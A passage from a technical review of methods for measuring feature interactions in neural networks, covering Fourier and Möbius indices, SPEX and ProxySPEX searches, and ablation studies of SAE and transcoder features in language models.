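$$\text{BII}(S) = (-2)^{|S|} F(S), \qquad m(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T)$$

A Fourier coefficient is a rescaled Banzhaf interaction index. The Möbius coefficient of a set also adds the Fourier coefficients of all its supersets, because it measures the interaction when every other feature is absent, and the parity factor of an absent feature is +1.

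For the product of three, every Fourier coefficient is 1/8 or −1/8. Each pair has a coefficient of 1/8, so its Banzhaf index is $4 \times 1/8 = 1/2$, as before. Its Möbius coefficient also includes the triple's coefficient of −1/8, so it is $4 \times (1/8 - 1/8) = 0$.

Whether a function looks simple depends on the transform. The product of three features has one nonzero Möbius coefficient and eight nonzero Fourier coefficients. Parity of three features (1 when an odd number are present) has seven nonzero Möbius coefficients but only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, one of which is the constant. Anyone who claims that a model has few interactions should therefore say which terms they are counting.

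The parity terms are orthogonal, so their squared coefficients divide the variance of the output over random coalitions. For the product of three features, the variance is $7/64$. The three single features account for $3/7$ of it, the three pairs for $3/7$ and the triple for $1/7$. An additive approximation explains 43% of the variance even though no feature has an effect by itself, so a fairly good additive fit is weak evidence that a model's features act independently.

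Orthogonality also helps with noisy outputs. The Möbius coefficient of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the coefficient's error is $32\sigma$. A Fourier coefficient of the same ten-feature function averages these outputs, so its error is $\sigma/32$. This is one reason Kang and colleagues estimate Fourier coefficients first when they search for sparse interactions. The advantage partly disappears if an analyst converts all of them to Möbius coefficients, because the conversion increases the errors again.

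### Indices based on gradients

The indices so far use only two values of each feature, present and absent. Gradient-based indices also use the values in between. Integrated gradients, introduced earlier for circuit edges, attributes an output by accumulating the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, apply the method twice. The attribution of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so a second application can attribute it to feature $j$. For two different features, this gives the Integrated Hessians value

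$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

The values for all ordered pairs, including each feature with itself, add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Janizek and colleagues used these values to compare two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer that correctly judged it positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler network that judged it negative had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad".

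These values are not on the same scale as the four-way difference. For $ab$ at $a = b = 1$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/2, and applying it again splits each half equally between the two features. The pair receives 1/2 in total across its two orders, and each feature keeps 1/4 as its "main effect", although neither changes the output alone. For $abc$, each pair receives 2/9 and each feature 1/9.

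*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends the method to any order by applying integrated gradients repeatedly. Three applications to $abc$ produce 27 equal terms, of which only six involve all three features, so the extended method attributes only 2/9 of the output to the triple, even though the output depends entirely on it. In a synthetic test with products of two and three inputs, the method recovered the known pattern of interactions from a model fitted to 500 samples. The paper also presents the second-order values as a graph. An edge between two inputs in this graph shows that they jointly affect the output, whereas an edge in an attribution graph shows that one node feeds another.

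Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, extend Möbius coefficients to continuous inputs and show that many methods differ only in how they distribute the resulting pure interactions. Under certain continuity conditions, a gradient method's attributions for products of powers determine its attributions for every function with a convergent power series. For $a^2b$ at $a = b = 1$, integrated gradients gives 2/3 of the credit to $a$ and 1/3 to $b$, in proportion to their exponents. The Shapley value gives each 1/2 because it uses only the endpoints 0 and 1, where $a^2$ and $a$ are equal.

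Second derivatives miss interactions in networks built from ReLUs, as in the earlier example of the conjunction $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. Sampling these derivatives along a path rarely helps, because they are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist.

Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with the smooth function

$$\text{SoftPlus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

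which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The network needs no retraining. Its curvature is now spread over a narrow band around each kink, where the integral can detect it. For the conjunction at $a = b = 1$ with a baseline of zero, the pair's combined value approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2$, or about 0.35, as $\beta$ increases. Each feature keeps about 0.33. Smoothing therefore recovers the missing interaction, but still not the value of 1 from the four measurements.

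Lowering $\beta$ makes the integral easier to estimate but changes the network more. For a single SoftPlus unit, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of sample points, and this bound grows with $\beta^2$. Even ordinary integrated gradients can be undefined for functions with kinks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(a,b)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where the whole path lies on the line where the gradient doesn't exist. The four-way difference needs no gradient and gives −1 for this example.

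### Internal features as players

Most of these indices were designed for inputs such as words or pixels. The formulas work just as well for SAE or transcoder features, but the set function is harder to define and interpret.

Zero is a more natural baseline for a sparse feature than for a pixel, since most features are inactive on any given prompt, but the combinations of features that the indices test are less natural. If 100 features are active, a random coalition in the Banzhaf index almost always contains between 35 and 65 of them. The model may never produce such activations by itself, and its response to them may be poor evidence of how the intact model computes. Normalisation adds to the problem because it scales up the remaining features when many are removed, so part of the index would measure rescaling. The Shapley interaction index gives every coalition size equal weight, so it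 includes both nearly complete and nearly empty coalitions. Studies of how the working model behaves therefore have good reason to report interactions in the intact model as well.

Internal features also cause one another. In the earlier chain, where the output is $B = 2A = 4$, a researcher who counts $B$ as present while $A$ is absent can let $B$ respond to the loss of $A$ or hold it at 4:

| Meaning of "present" for $B$ | Only $A$ | Only $B$ | Both | Interaction | Shapley values of $A$, $B$ |
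|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed to respond | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2, 2 |
| Held at 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0, 4 |

Letting $B$ respond measures total effects, including those of the chain, while holding it fixed measures direct effects. When $B$ responds, the symmetry axiom requires equal credit because the set function doesn't encode which feature comes first.

One way to include that information is to restrict the orders in which features arrive. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the Shapley-Taylor index remains efficient under any distribution of orders. But the restriction generally gives up symmetry, and the result depends on which feature is added first. If $B$ can respond, whichever of $A$ and $B$ is added second gets all the credit.

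An index also depends on which output the researcher chose for $v$. If $v$ is a final logit, a large interaction shows that two features affect it jointly, but not whether they combine at a threshold, in an attention head or along a chain. The interaction also depends on the scale of the output. If a logit difference is 0 with neither feature, 2 with either one and 4 with both, the features have no interaction on that scale. When the logit difference is converted to a probability between the two answers, those values become 0.5, 0.881 and 0.982, and the interaction becomes −0.28.

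A researcher can locate an interaction by treating one node's activation as the output and its direct inputs as the players. In the local replacement model, any interactions among a transcoder feature's direct inputs come from that feature's threshold.

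## Finding interactions among hundreds or thousands of features

Computing an exact interaction index requires the model's output for every coalition of features. Twenty features have 190 pairs and about a million coalitions, while a thousand features have 499,500 pairs, 166 million sets of three and about $10^{301}$ coalitions. Measuring only the pairwise interactions in the intact model would still take 500,501 runs per prompt for a thousand features. Methods for this many features therefore assume that most interactions are negligible and try to find the large ones without checking every interaction.

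### How SPEX searches

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, looks for large Fourier coefficients. It assumes that few coefficients are large and that the large ones involve few features. If so, a researcher can measure the sum of many coefficients, since most of them add almost nothing to it.

Suppose that three features have the binary codes 01, 10 and 11. The code of a set is the XOR of its members' codes, taken bit by bit, so the pair {1, 2} has the code 11, the same as feature 3. The full Fourier transform needs all eight coalitions. Four coalitions chosen to match the codes give four sums instead, one for each code $c$:

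$$U(c) = \sum_{S:\ \text{code}(S)\,=\,c} F(S)$$

The sum for 11 is $F(\{3\}) + F(\{1,2\})$. If only one of these is large, the sum is close to it, but the researcher can't yet tell which one. The researcher then flips feature 3 in all four coalitions, masking it where it was present and restoring it where it was masked. Flipping a group of features reverses the sign of $F(S)$ in the sum whenever $S$ contains an odd number of them. If the sum changes sign, the large coefficient belongs to feature 3, and otherwise it belongs to the pair.

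In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues give every feature a random eight-bit code, so 256 masks sort all the coefficients into 256 sums. They use a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communication, to choose which groups to flip. This gives every set of up to five features its own pattern of sign changes. The basic decoder always identifies a set if its size plus the number of misread signs is at most five. For an interaction among five features, that guarantee holds only if every sign is read correctly, although a more elaborate decoder can sometimes recover the interaction despite misread signs.

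Some sums contain two or more large coefficients. SPEX uses three independent assignments of codes, so coefficients that share a sum under one assignment are usually in different sums under another. Each time it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in all three assignments, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its sum. For 467 to 973 features, SPEX takes 3 assignments × 256 masks × 51 versions (the original and 50 flips), or 39,168 model runs. For a thousand features it takes 43,008, fewer than a tenth of the runs needed to test every pair.

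### How well SPEX predicts outputs

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. A small DistilBERT model classified film reviews, with words as features. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several articles, and from DROP, which require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph. The features were sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP. Faithfulness is $R^2$, the share of the variance in the model's output over random masks that the fitted function explains:

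| Task | Features | SPEX | Best additive method | Best index that checks every set up to some order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
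| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

Interactions matter in these models, and SPEX keeps some of the benefit of modeling them at input lengths where the exhaustive indices are too slow to run. But its lead over additive methods is fairly small on the longest inputs, and it leaves almost half of the variance unexplained on DROP.

A low number of coefficients doesn't show that the remaining interactions are negligible. SPEX kept an average of 370 for reviews of 8 to 15 words, or 37% of all possible coefficients, but only 82 for reviews of more than a thousand words. The model seems unlikely to combine fewer words in a longer review. More probably, each coefficient is smaller in a long review and the search misses more of them.

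The individual interactions that SPEX finds can still be informative. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the top third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In another example, GPT-4o mini failed 92% of the time on a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever achieves nothing. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful fourth-order interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever".

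In a follow-up test reported in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" had little effect, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that the four words matter jointly. Showing that the interaction is of order four would also require replacing each smaller combination of them.

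### A tree model as a stand-in

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt is a lot for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by also assuming hierarchy, meaning that when a set of features has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. To test this, they listed the sets with the $k$ largest coefficients and calculated, for each set, what fraction of its subsets with one feature fewer were also on the list. If the list is the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the fractions are 1, 1, 1 and ½ (the empty set counts as 1), and the average is 7/8. On 20 examples each of review classification and image captioning, the average was above 80%.

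A function can have this kind of hierarchy even if the smaller groups have no effects of their own. The product of three features has eight equally large Fourier coefficients, so it scores 100% for $k = 8$, although no feature or pair changes the output alone. The coefficients in the test also came from SPEX, which may miss sets that don't fit the pattern.

ProxySPEX works as follows:

1. Mask random subsets of the features and record the language model's outputs.
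2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to these outputs. These are many small decision trees, each trained on the errors left by the earlier ones.
3. Compute the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. Where a tree branches on feature $i$, the coefficient of a set $S$ without $i$ is half the sum of the two branches' coefficients for $S$, and the coefficient of $S \cup i$ is half their difference.
4. Keep the largest coefficients (about 200 were enough in two of the tasks) and, if it reduces the error on held-out masks, refit their values.

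The search uses the trees instead of the language model, which takes more compute and only has to run in step 1. Trees suit hierarchical functions because they are built one branch at a time. For an AND of $a$ and $b$, the average output is ½ when $a$ is present and 0 when it is absent, so branching on $a$ reduces the error and a second branch on $b$ completes the conjunction. For XOR, the average is ½ whether $a$ is present or absent, so a first branch on $a$ doesn't reduce the error and the algorithm has no basis for choosing it.

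Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation. They built functions from ten random parities of five features each, with no smaller terms, and the trees fitted them poorly. SPEX doesn't need hierarchy, and each of these parities is a single coefficient within its limit of five features. SPEX is therefore the better choice when a researcher suspects interactions that occur without smaller ones among the same features.

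On real models, this assumption let ProxySPEX match SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the model runs, both for DistilBERT on film reviews and for the image-and-text model CLIP on captions. The speedup in total time was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse additive model across these two tasks plus HotpotQA and DROP.

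### Attention heads and training examples as features

The same search works on any component a researcher can remove. Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers (96 heads) at a time. They zeroed random subsets of heads 5,000 times and recorded the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. In layers 1 to 3, the heads contributed mostly independently. Interactions explained more of the variance in layers 14 to 16 and 30 to 32, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Accounting for these interactions helped the researchers choose which heads to prune.

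Heads in one layer can't receive each other's output, so chains don't explain these interactions. The experimental design may explain some of them. After zeroing heads, the researchers scaled up the remaining heads' output to compensate. With 16 of 32 heads left, the multiplier is 2, and removing one more head raises it to 2.13 for all the others. Each head's contribution therefore depends on how many others remain, which isn't true in the unmodified layer. The rescaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase in later layers. Measuring accuracy instead of logits can also create interactions.

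The largest application of ProxySPEX treats 50,000 training images as features. The output is an image classifier's confidence on a test image after training on a random half of those images. Researchers had already trained 300,000 such classifiers for an earlier study. ProxySPEX found redundant groups of near-duplicate images, and groups from different classes that helped more together than separately.

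### The claim that networks reduce to AND and OR interactions

SPEX assumes sparsity, but Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University argues that sparsity is a general property of well-trained networks. In an early version of this argument, Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, presented a network's interactions as a sparse causal graph. The current version, by Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, writes the output as

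$$h(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} I^{\text{and}}_T + \sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} I^{\text{or}}_T$$

An AND term contributes to the output when all its features are present, and an OR term contributes when at least one is. If only AND terms are used, their coefficients are the Möbius coefficients. Adding OR terms can shorten the description, since an OR of ten features takes one OR term but 1,023 AND terms.

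Zhang and colleagues tested image classifiers, a 3D-shape classifier, and language models with up to about 14 billion parameters. They divided each input into 9 or 10 parts, such as phrases or image patches. Of the 1,024 or 2,048 possible interactions per input, an average of 10 to 79 were sizeable, depending on the model. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the model's outputs for all masked versions of an input with an $R^2$ of about 0.997.

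Ten features give 1,024 outputs, and the formula has 2,048 adjustable terms, enough to fit any function, so an exact match would be no evidence. The group's fitting procedure also searches for the sparsest description within a small tolerance. Matching 1,024 outputs with 100 terms is still a compression, which wouldn't be possible for a function without structure. But the result for ten parts of an input doesn't establish that the interactions among a thousand words or internal features are equally sparse.

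The group also checked whether interactions recur across images and 3D models. For faces with glasses, divided into nine parts, the 100 most common interactions covered 83% of the sizeable ones in an average image. For 3D models of motorbikes, the figure was 69%. They also trained two image classifiers on separate halves of a dataset. More than 70% of the first classifier's individual effects also appeared in the second, compared with about 33% of its sixth-order interactions. High-order interactions are therefore more likely to be specific to one trained network.

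### What the proofs assume

The first proof, in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023), has three conditions: the network has no interactions above some maximum order, its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence doesn't fall too sharply when parts of the input are masked. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), from the same group, acknowledges that it is hard to verify strictly whether real networks meet these conditions, and that the proof didn't cover AND and OR terms used together.

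The 2026 version covers both kinds of term and has two criteria. Let $\bar v^{(k)}$ be the average output over all coalitions of $k$ features. It must increase with $k$, and its slope must change only gradually:

$$\left|\bar v^{(k+2)} - 2\bar v^{(k+1)} + \bar v^{(k)}\right| \leq \frac{C}{n}$$

Both criteria concern averages, so a function can meet them and still contain many interactions that cancel out in the average. For example, adding $x_1x_2 - x_3x_4$ to a function leaves every $\bar v^{(k)}$ unchanged, because the two products have the same average at each coalition size.

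Zhang and colleagues deal with this through a cancellation factor $\eta$ in their bound on the number of interactions larger than $\epsilon$:

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

Here $M$ is the smallest total interaction strength that fits the averages when positive and negative terms of the same order can cancel. The factor $\eta$ is near 0 if they cancel almost completely and 1 if they don't cancel at all. The researchers measured $\eta$ rather than deriving it from the two criteria, and it was above 0.1 for 97% of the language-model inputs and 87% of the image inputs. Measuring $\eta$ requires knowing the total strength of all the interactions, and that total already limits how many can be large. The theorem is therefore better understood as relating sparsity to a lack of cancellation than as a proof that trained networks must be sparse.

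The group itself has raised other doubts. In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) wrote that there was no solid guarantee that the interactions represent meaningful concepts, though they offered experiments on sparsity and transfer as partial evidence that the interactions do. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) warns that slight noise in the output can greatly change the high-order terms, so the method also fits a correction for noise. Kang and colleagues preferred the Fourier transform because of this same weakness in Möbius coefficients.

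Zhang and colleagues also concede that AND and OR terms are only one possible description of a network and not fully equivalent to the function it computes. They regard interactions as a property of the whole network, not of particular neurons or circuits. A short list of interactions can therefore predict a network's outputs on masked inputs without identifying the internal steps that produce them.

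### Dense interactions and the choice of baseline

SPEX can identify a coefficient only if it is nearly alone in one of its sums. With 100 large coefficients and 256 sums, each coefficient has a 68% chance of being alone under one assignment of codes, and a 97% chance of being alone under at least one of the three. With 1,000 large coefficients, these chances drop to 2% and 6%, so the decoder can identify few coefficients to start from. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

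Simple conjunctions can also be dense in the Fourier basis that SPEX uses. An AND of ten features has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size, many of them involving more than five features.

The baseline can also create or remove sparsity. Take the product of ten features that all equal 1. If absent features become 0, the only nonzero Möbius coefficient is that of the full set. If they become 0.5, all 1,024 Möbius coefficients equal 1/1,024. The Fourier coefficients change in the opposite direction. They are all the same size with a baseline of 0, but they shrink as the sets get larger when the baseline is 0.5. The constant is then 0.056, each single feature's coefficient is 0.019 in size, and each pair's is 0.006. Ren and colleagues mention that Zhang's group has used sparsity as a criterion for choosing baselines. That is sensible for getting a short explanation, but sparsity found in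 this way is weaker evidence about the network.

### Searching among SAE and transcoder features

The obvious next step for attribution graphs would be to run a coalition search on a prompt's active features. The April 2026 overview by Butler and colleagues describes uses on prompts, training examples and attention heads, but none on SAE or transcoder features. *PolySAE* (2026) models interactions between SAE features by changing the decoder, so that features for "coffee" and "star" could jointly add a direction for "Starbucks" that neither adds alone. This describes how features combine in one activation vector, while a coalition search would measure how they jointly affect the model's output.

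Claude 3.5 Haiku's largest transcoder has 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt has 4,700. By the formula that Kang and colleagues use, SPEX would need about 51,000 runs for that many features, not many more than for a thousand, so the number of features isn't the main obstacle. It is less clear whether the interactions would be sparse enough. Both search methods also remove about half of the features at a time, so they would face the problems of unnatural activations and of chains between features described in the previous section.

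## How much features interact in measured models

Searching for interactions among thousands of SAE features is still mostly a proposal, but researchers have measured interactions in small groups. The most systematic test so far is in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026), which measures how well the sum of individual feature effects predicts a model's output when several features are missing at once.

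### The SAE additivity residual

For each prompt, Ma and colleagues took the 16 SAE features with the largest activations at one layer and token position. To remove a feature, they subtracted its activation times its decoder vector from the model's own activation vector. The rest of the vector stayed the same, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so keeping all 16 features leaves the original activation unchanged. The rest of the model then ran normally, and the output $v(S)$ was the logit of the right answer or a logit difference.

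Their measure, the SAE additivity residual (SAR), is the share of the output's variance over random coalitions that the best description of order $r$ leaves unexplained. If each feature is present with probability one half, this share follows directly from the Fourier coefficients:

$$\text{SAR}_r = \frac{\sum_{|S|>r} F(S)^2}{\sum_{|S|\geq 1} F(S)^2}$$

A sum of separate effects has an $\text{SAR}_1$ of 0, an AND of two features has 1/3, and an XOR has 1.

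Sixteen features have 65,536 coalitions. Ma and colleagues sampled 384 per prompt, fitted their models to 256 of them and tested the predictions on the other 128. The first-order model has 17 coefficients and the pairwise model has 137. With 1,000 prompts for each combination of model and behaviour, the median first-order residuals were:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
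| Copying a repeated name | 0.037 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.031 |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.082 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.077 |
| IOI | 0.042 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| Comparing two numbers | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.056 |

Individual effects therefore explain 92% to 98% of the variance, and they also rank coalitions well. On a smaller set of prompts, the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured outputs averaged 0.978 with individual effects alone and 0.996 with pairs added. Adding pairs improved the correlation in all 18 combinations. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 random third-order terms, the ranking was worse in every combination, so the gain from pairs doesn't come just from having more coefficients.

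Interactions of order three or more probably account for only about 0.4% of the variance. The reported second-order residual was higher, at 0.0092 across the 18 combinations, but fitting 137 coefficients to 256 samples inflates the error on new samples by a factor of about 2.2. With 160 samples, the reported residual was 0.031 and the factor is about 7.2. Dividing each residual by its factor gives 0.004 in both cases.

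### What a small residual allows

The residual can be small even when interactions are large. Suppose each of the 16 features adds 1 to the output, and the features form eight separate pairs, each of which adds another 1 when both members are present. Every feature then takes part in an interaction as large as its own separate effect, but the residual is only 0.053, well within the range in the table.

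In this example, the "individual effect" that the first-order model assigns to each feature is 1.5, the feature's average effect over random coalitions, or Banzhaf value. Removing one feature from the intact model lowers the output by 2. The 16 single-ablation effects therefore sum to 32, but removing all the features lowers the output by only 24. The high rank correlations therefore show that a well-chosen number for each feature, fitted to many joint ablations, predicts other joint ablations of the same features. They don't show that the effects of single ablations add up.

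Predictions about direction were less reliable than the rankings suggest. The first-order model was wrong about whether the output would rise or fall, compared with the intact model, in 5% to 13% of held-out coalitions, depending on the combination. Adding pairwise terms lowered this error rate to 2% to 11%.

The residuals in the table also come from fairly late layers, from 21 to 24. Interactions were usually larger when the researchers intervened earlier:

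| Model and behaviour | Early layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, copying | 0.298 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B, copying | 0.177 | 0.020 |
| Mistral-7B, recalling a fact | 0.266 | 0.055 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, recalling a fact | 0.282 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, copying | 0.200 | 0.256 |

The last row is the only increase among the nine comparisons in the three main models. An early change passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output, so the residual should decline somewhat with depth. Adding more features to the test also raised the residual. In Gemma-3 1B, going from 6 to 20 features raised it from 0.046 to 0.087 for comparing numbers and from 0.055 to 0.069 for IOI.

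When Ma and colleagues subtracted only half of each feature instead of removing it completely, the first-order residual fell in eight of nine cases. This fits the earlier finding that interactions come mostly from curvature and shrink as the change gets smaller.

Reconstruction error, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, does not predict interactions. Across six SAEs trained for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, it was nearly unrelated to how often the first-order model predicted the wrong direction, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. The additivity residual had correlations of 0.27 to 0.43 with the rate of wrong directions, partly because both measures come from the same coalitions.

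### Learned features and rotated ones

Small residuals could mean that the rest of the model responds almost linearly, whatever directions a researcher removes. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 feature contributions with 16 mixtures of them. If $D$ is the matrix whose columns are the original contributions, the mixtures are the columns of $DQ$, where $Q$ is a random orthogonal matrix with $Q\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. The mixtures span the same space and have the same sum as the original contributions.

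With three features, for example, one possible mixture is

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\delta_1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\delta_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\delta_3$$

where $\delta_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. The other two mixtures have the same form, with the negative weight on $\delta_2$ or $\delta_3$.

The learned features had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 combinations. The gap was widest in Mistral-7B for agreement (0.022 against 0.120) and pronouns (0.024 against 0.141). The gap was close to zero for comparing numbers in the same model (0.065 against 0.066) and for IOI in Gemma-3 4B (0.021 against 0.024).

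Removing random mixtures changes the activation by the same mean squared amount as removing random features, so larger disturbances don't explain the gap. A better explanation is that some of the model's curvature is in its response to each feature separately. If later layers apply a separate threshold to each feature, switching a feature on or off uses only two points on its response curve, so the effects of different features add up exactly. Removing a mixture changes several features by fractional amounts, and the thresholds then produce interactions between mixtures.

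The comparison is good evidence that SAE features are better units than arbitrary mixtures of them. But this is a fairly weak test, because a mixture can give a feature a negative activation, which never happens in an ordinary SAE.

### Why steering directions interact more

Ma and colleagues found much larger interactions when they added directions instead of removing features. They took 16 published SAE directions meant to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They tested 1,024 combinations and used half of them for fitting.

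| | Removing active features | Adding steering directions |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One layer and token position | 16 different layers |
| Output | A logit or logit difference for one prompt | Accuracy on 1,400 questions |
| First-order residual | 0.015–0.082 | 0.642 |
| Rank correlation, individual effects | 0.978 | 0.587 |
| Rank correlation with pairs | 0.996 | 0.779 |

The two experiments differ in several ways that would each increase interactions. Features at the same layer and position can't affect one another, but a direction added at layer 12 changes the input to every later layer where the researchers add another. The steering experiment also measures a different output, accuracy. A question counts as correct only if the right letter has the highest logit, so accuracy changes only when the top letter changes. Even if the directions' effects on the logits added up exactly, their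 effects on accuracy would interact. The steering directions are also the same for every prompt, and adding them may produce activations that rarely occur without steering.

Because all of these changed at once, the experiment doesn't show which matters most. Measuring logits for the same combinations would separate the effect of the accuracy threshold from the rest.

The improvement from adding pairs also varied by subject. In chemistry the rank correlation rose from 0.317 to 0.713, but in law it fell from 0.506 to 0.416. Each subject had only 100 questions, so a few changed answers could affect these results a lot, and the pairwise model has many more coefficients that can fit such noise. Still, testing steering directions separately is a poor guide to their joint effect on accuracy.

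### Pruning transcoder features with pairwise scores

If features interact, a circuit built from individually important features may leave out some that matter only in combination. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) tried to correct for this in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* when pruning cross-layer transcoder features in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. Their basic method scores each feature occurrence (one feature at one token position) by attribution patching, the gradient estimate described earlier, summed over all the layers the feature writes to. It then keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring occurrences on each prompt.

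The version with synergy reconsiders the features near the cut-off. For each of these it samples eight partners from the features that are safely above the cut-off, and it measures

$$\text{Syn}(b,c) = M(\{b,c\}) - M(\{b\}) - M(\{c\})$$

where $M$ is how much of the task score the named features recover relative to a baseline. Since recovery at the baseline is zero, this is the four-way interaction $I$. The method takes the median over the eight partners, divides it by the partners' median individual effect, and replaces a negative result with zero. It then adds three times this value to the feature's standardised gradient score.

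Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with a layer 0 feature in Llama-3.2-1B that responds to tokens beginning with "J", such as "Jacob". Its gradient score was just below the cut-off, but the method kept it because it had a synergy of +0.156 with a layer 5 feature for given names. Its synergy with another layer 0 feature, specific to "Jacob", was −0.375, which they interpret as redundancy.

Both interpretations have the right sign. The negative case also avoids the series-path problem, because both features are at layer 0 and neither can feed the other. The positive case is less certain, since the "J" feature may feed the name feature. A plain chain gives a positive interaction when a researcher removes features, but a negative one when a researcher restores them in a corrupted run, because restoring either link restores the output. The term "recovery" suggests that features were restored,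 and if so, the positive score is better evidence that the two features combine.

Fidelity improved, but only for the smallest circuits. The measure is the KL divergence between the pruned and original models' next-token predictions, where lower is better. With 50 feature occurrences per prompt, the results were:

| Task and model | Gradient score | With synergy | Patching one feature at a time |
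|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Llama | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| IOI, Gemma | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Python docstrings, Llama | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Python docstrings, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

On IOI, 50 occurrences chosen with synergy did about as well as 75 chosen by gradient alone, which Chen and colleagues present as reducing the work of interpreting features by a third. The gain from synergy was at most 0.01 with 100 occurrences and had almost disappeared with 200. Even the improved 50-occurrence circuits recovered only 30% of Llama's logit difference on IOI and 34% of Gemma's.

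It is also unclear whether synergy caused the gain, because the method adds real measurements to a gradient estimate. Patching features one at a time, which ignores interactions, did as well on both Gemma tasks. A fairer control would rerank the same borderline features by their measured individual effects.

A less prominent result in the same work may be stronger evidence about interactions. In Llama, an average of only 255 of the roughly 4,188 active feature occurrences per prompt had a nonzero effect when patched alone. But enlarging the gradient-based IOI circuit from 200 to 800 occurrences lowered the KL divergence from 0.85 to 0.22. Most of those 800 therefore had no measurable effect alone, although including them made the circuit much better. Unless the patching test rounded small effects down to zero, their importance must depend on which other features are present.

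### Joint ablations in a single-cell model

The word "synergy" has the opposite sign in two studies that start from the intact model:

| Study | What counts as synergy | Interaction $I$ | Gate it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder pruning | Two features together recover more than the sum | Positive | AND |
| Single-cell model | Removing three features does more than the sum | Negative | OR |
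| Language features | Removing two features does more than the sum | Negative | OR |

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* tested Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer that treats genes as tokens. The study formed eight groups of three SAE features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11, mostly from the same biological pathway. It set every combination of the three to zero in 200 cells and measured the effects on features at layer 17. Of these effects, 94.1% were subadditive and only 0.14% were superadditive. The author concludes that the model has no higher-order logic gates that need several features from a pathway to be present at once.

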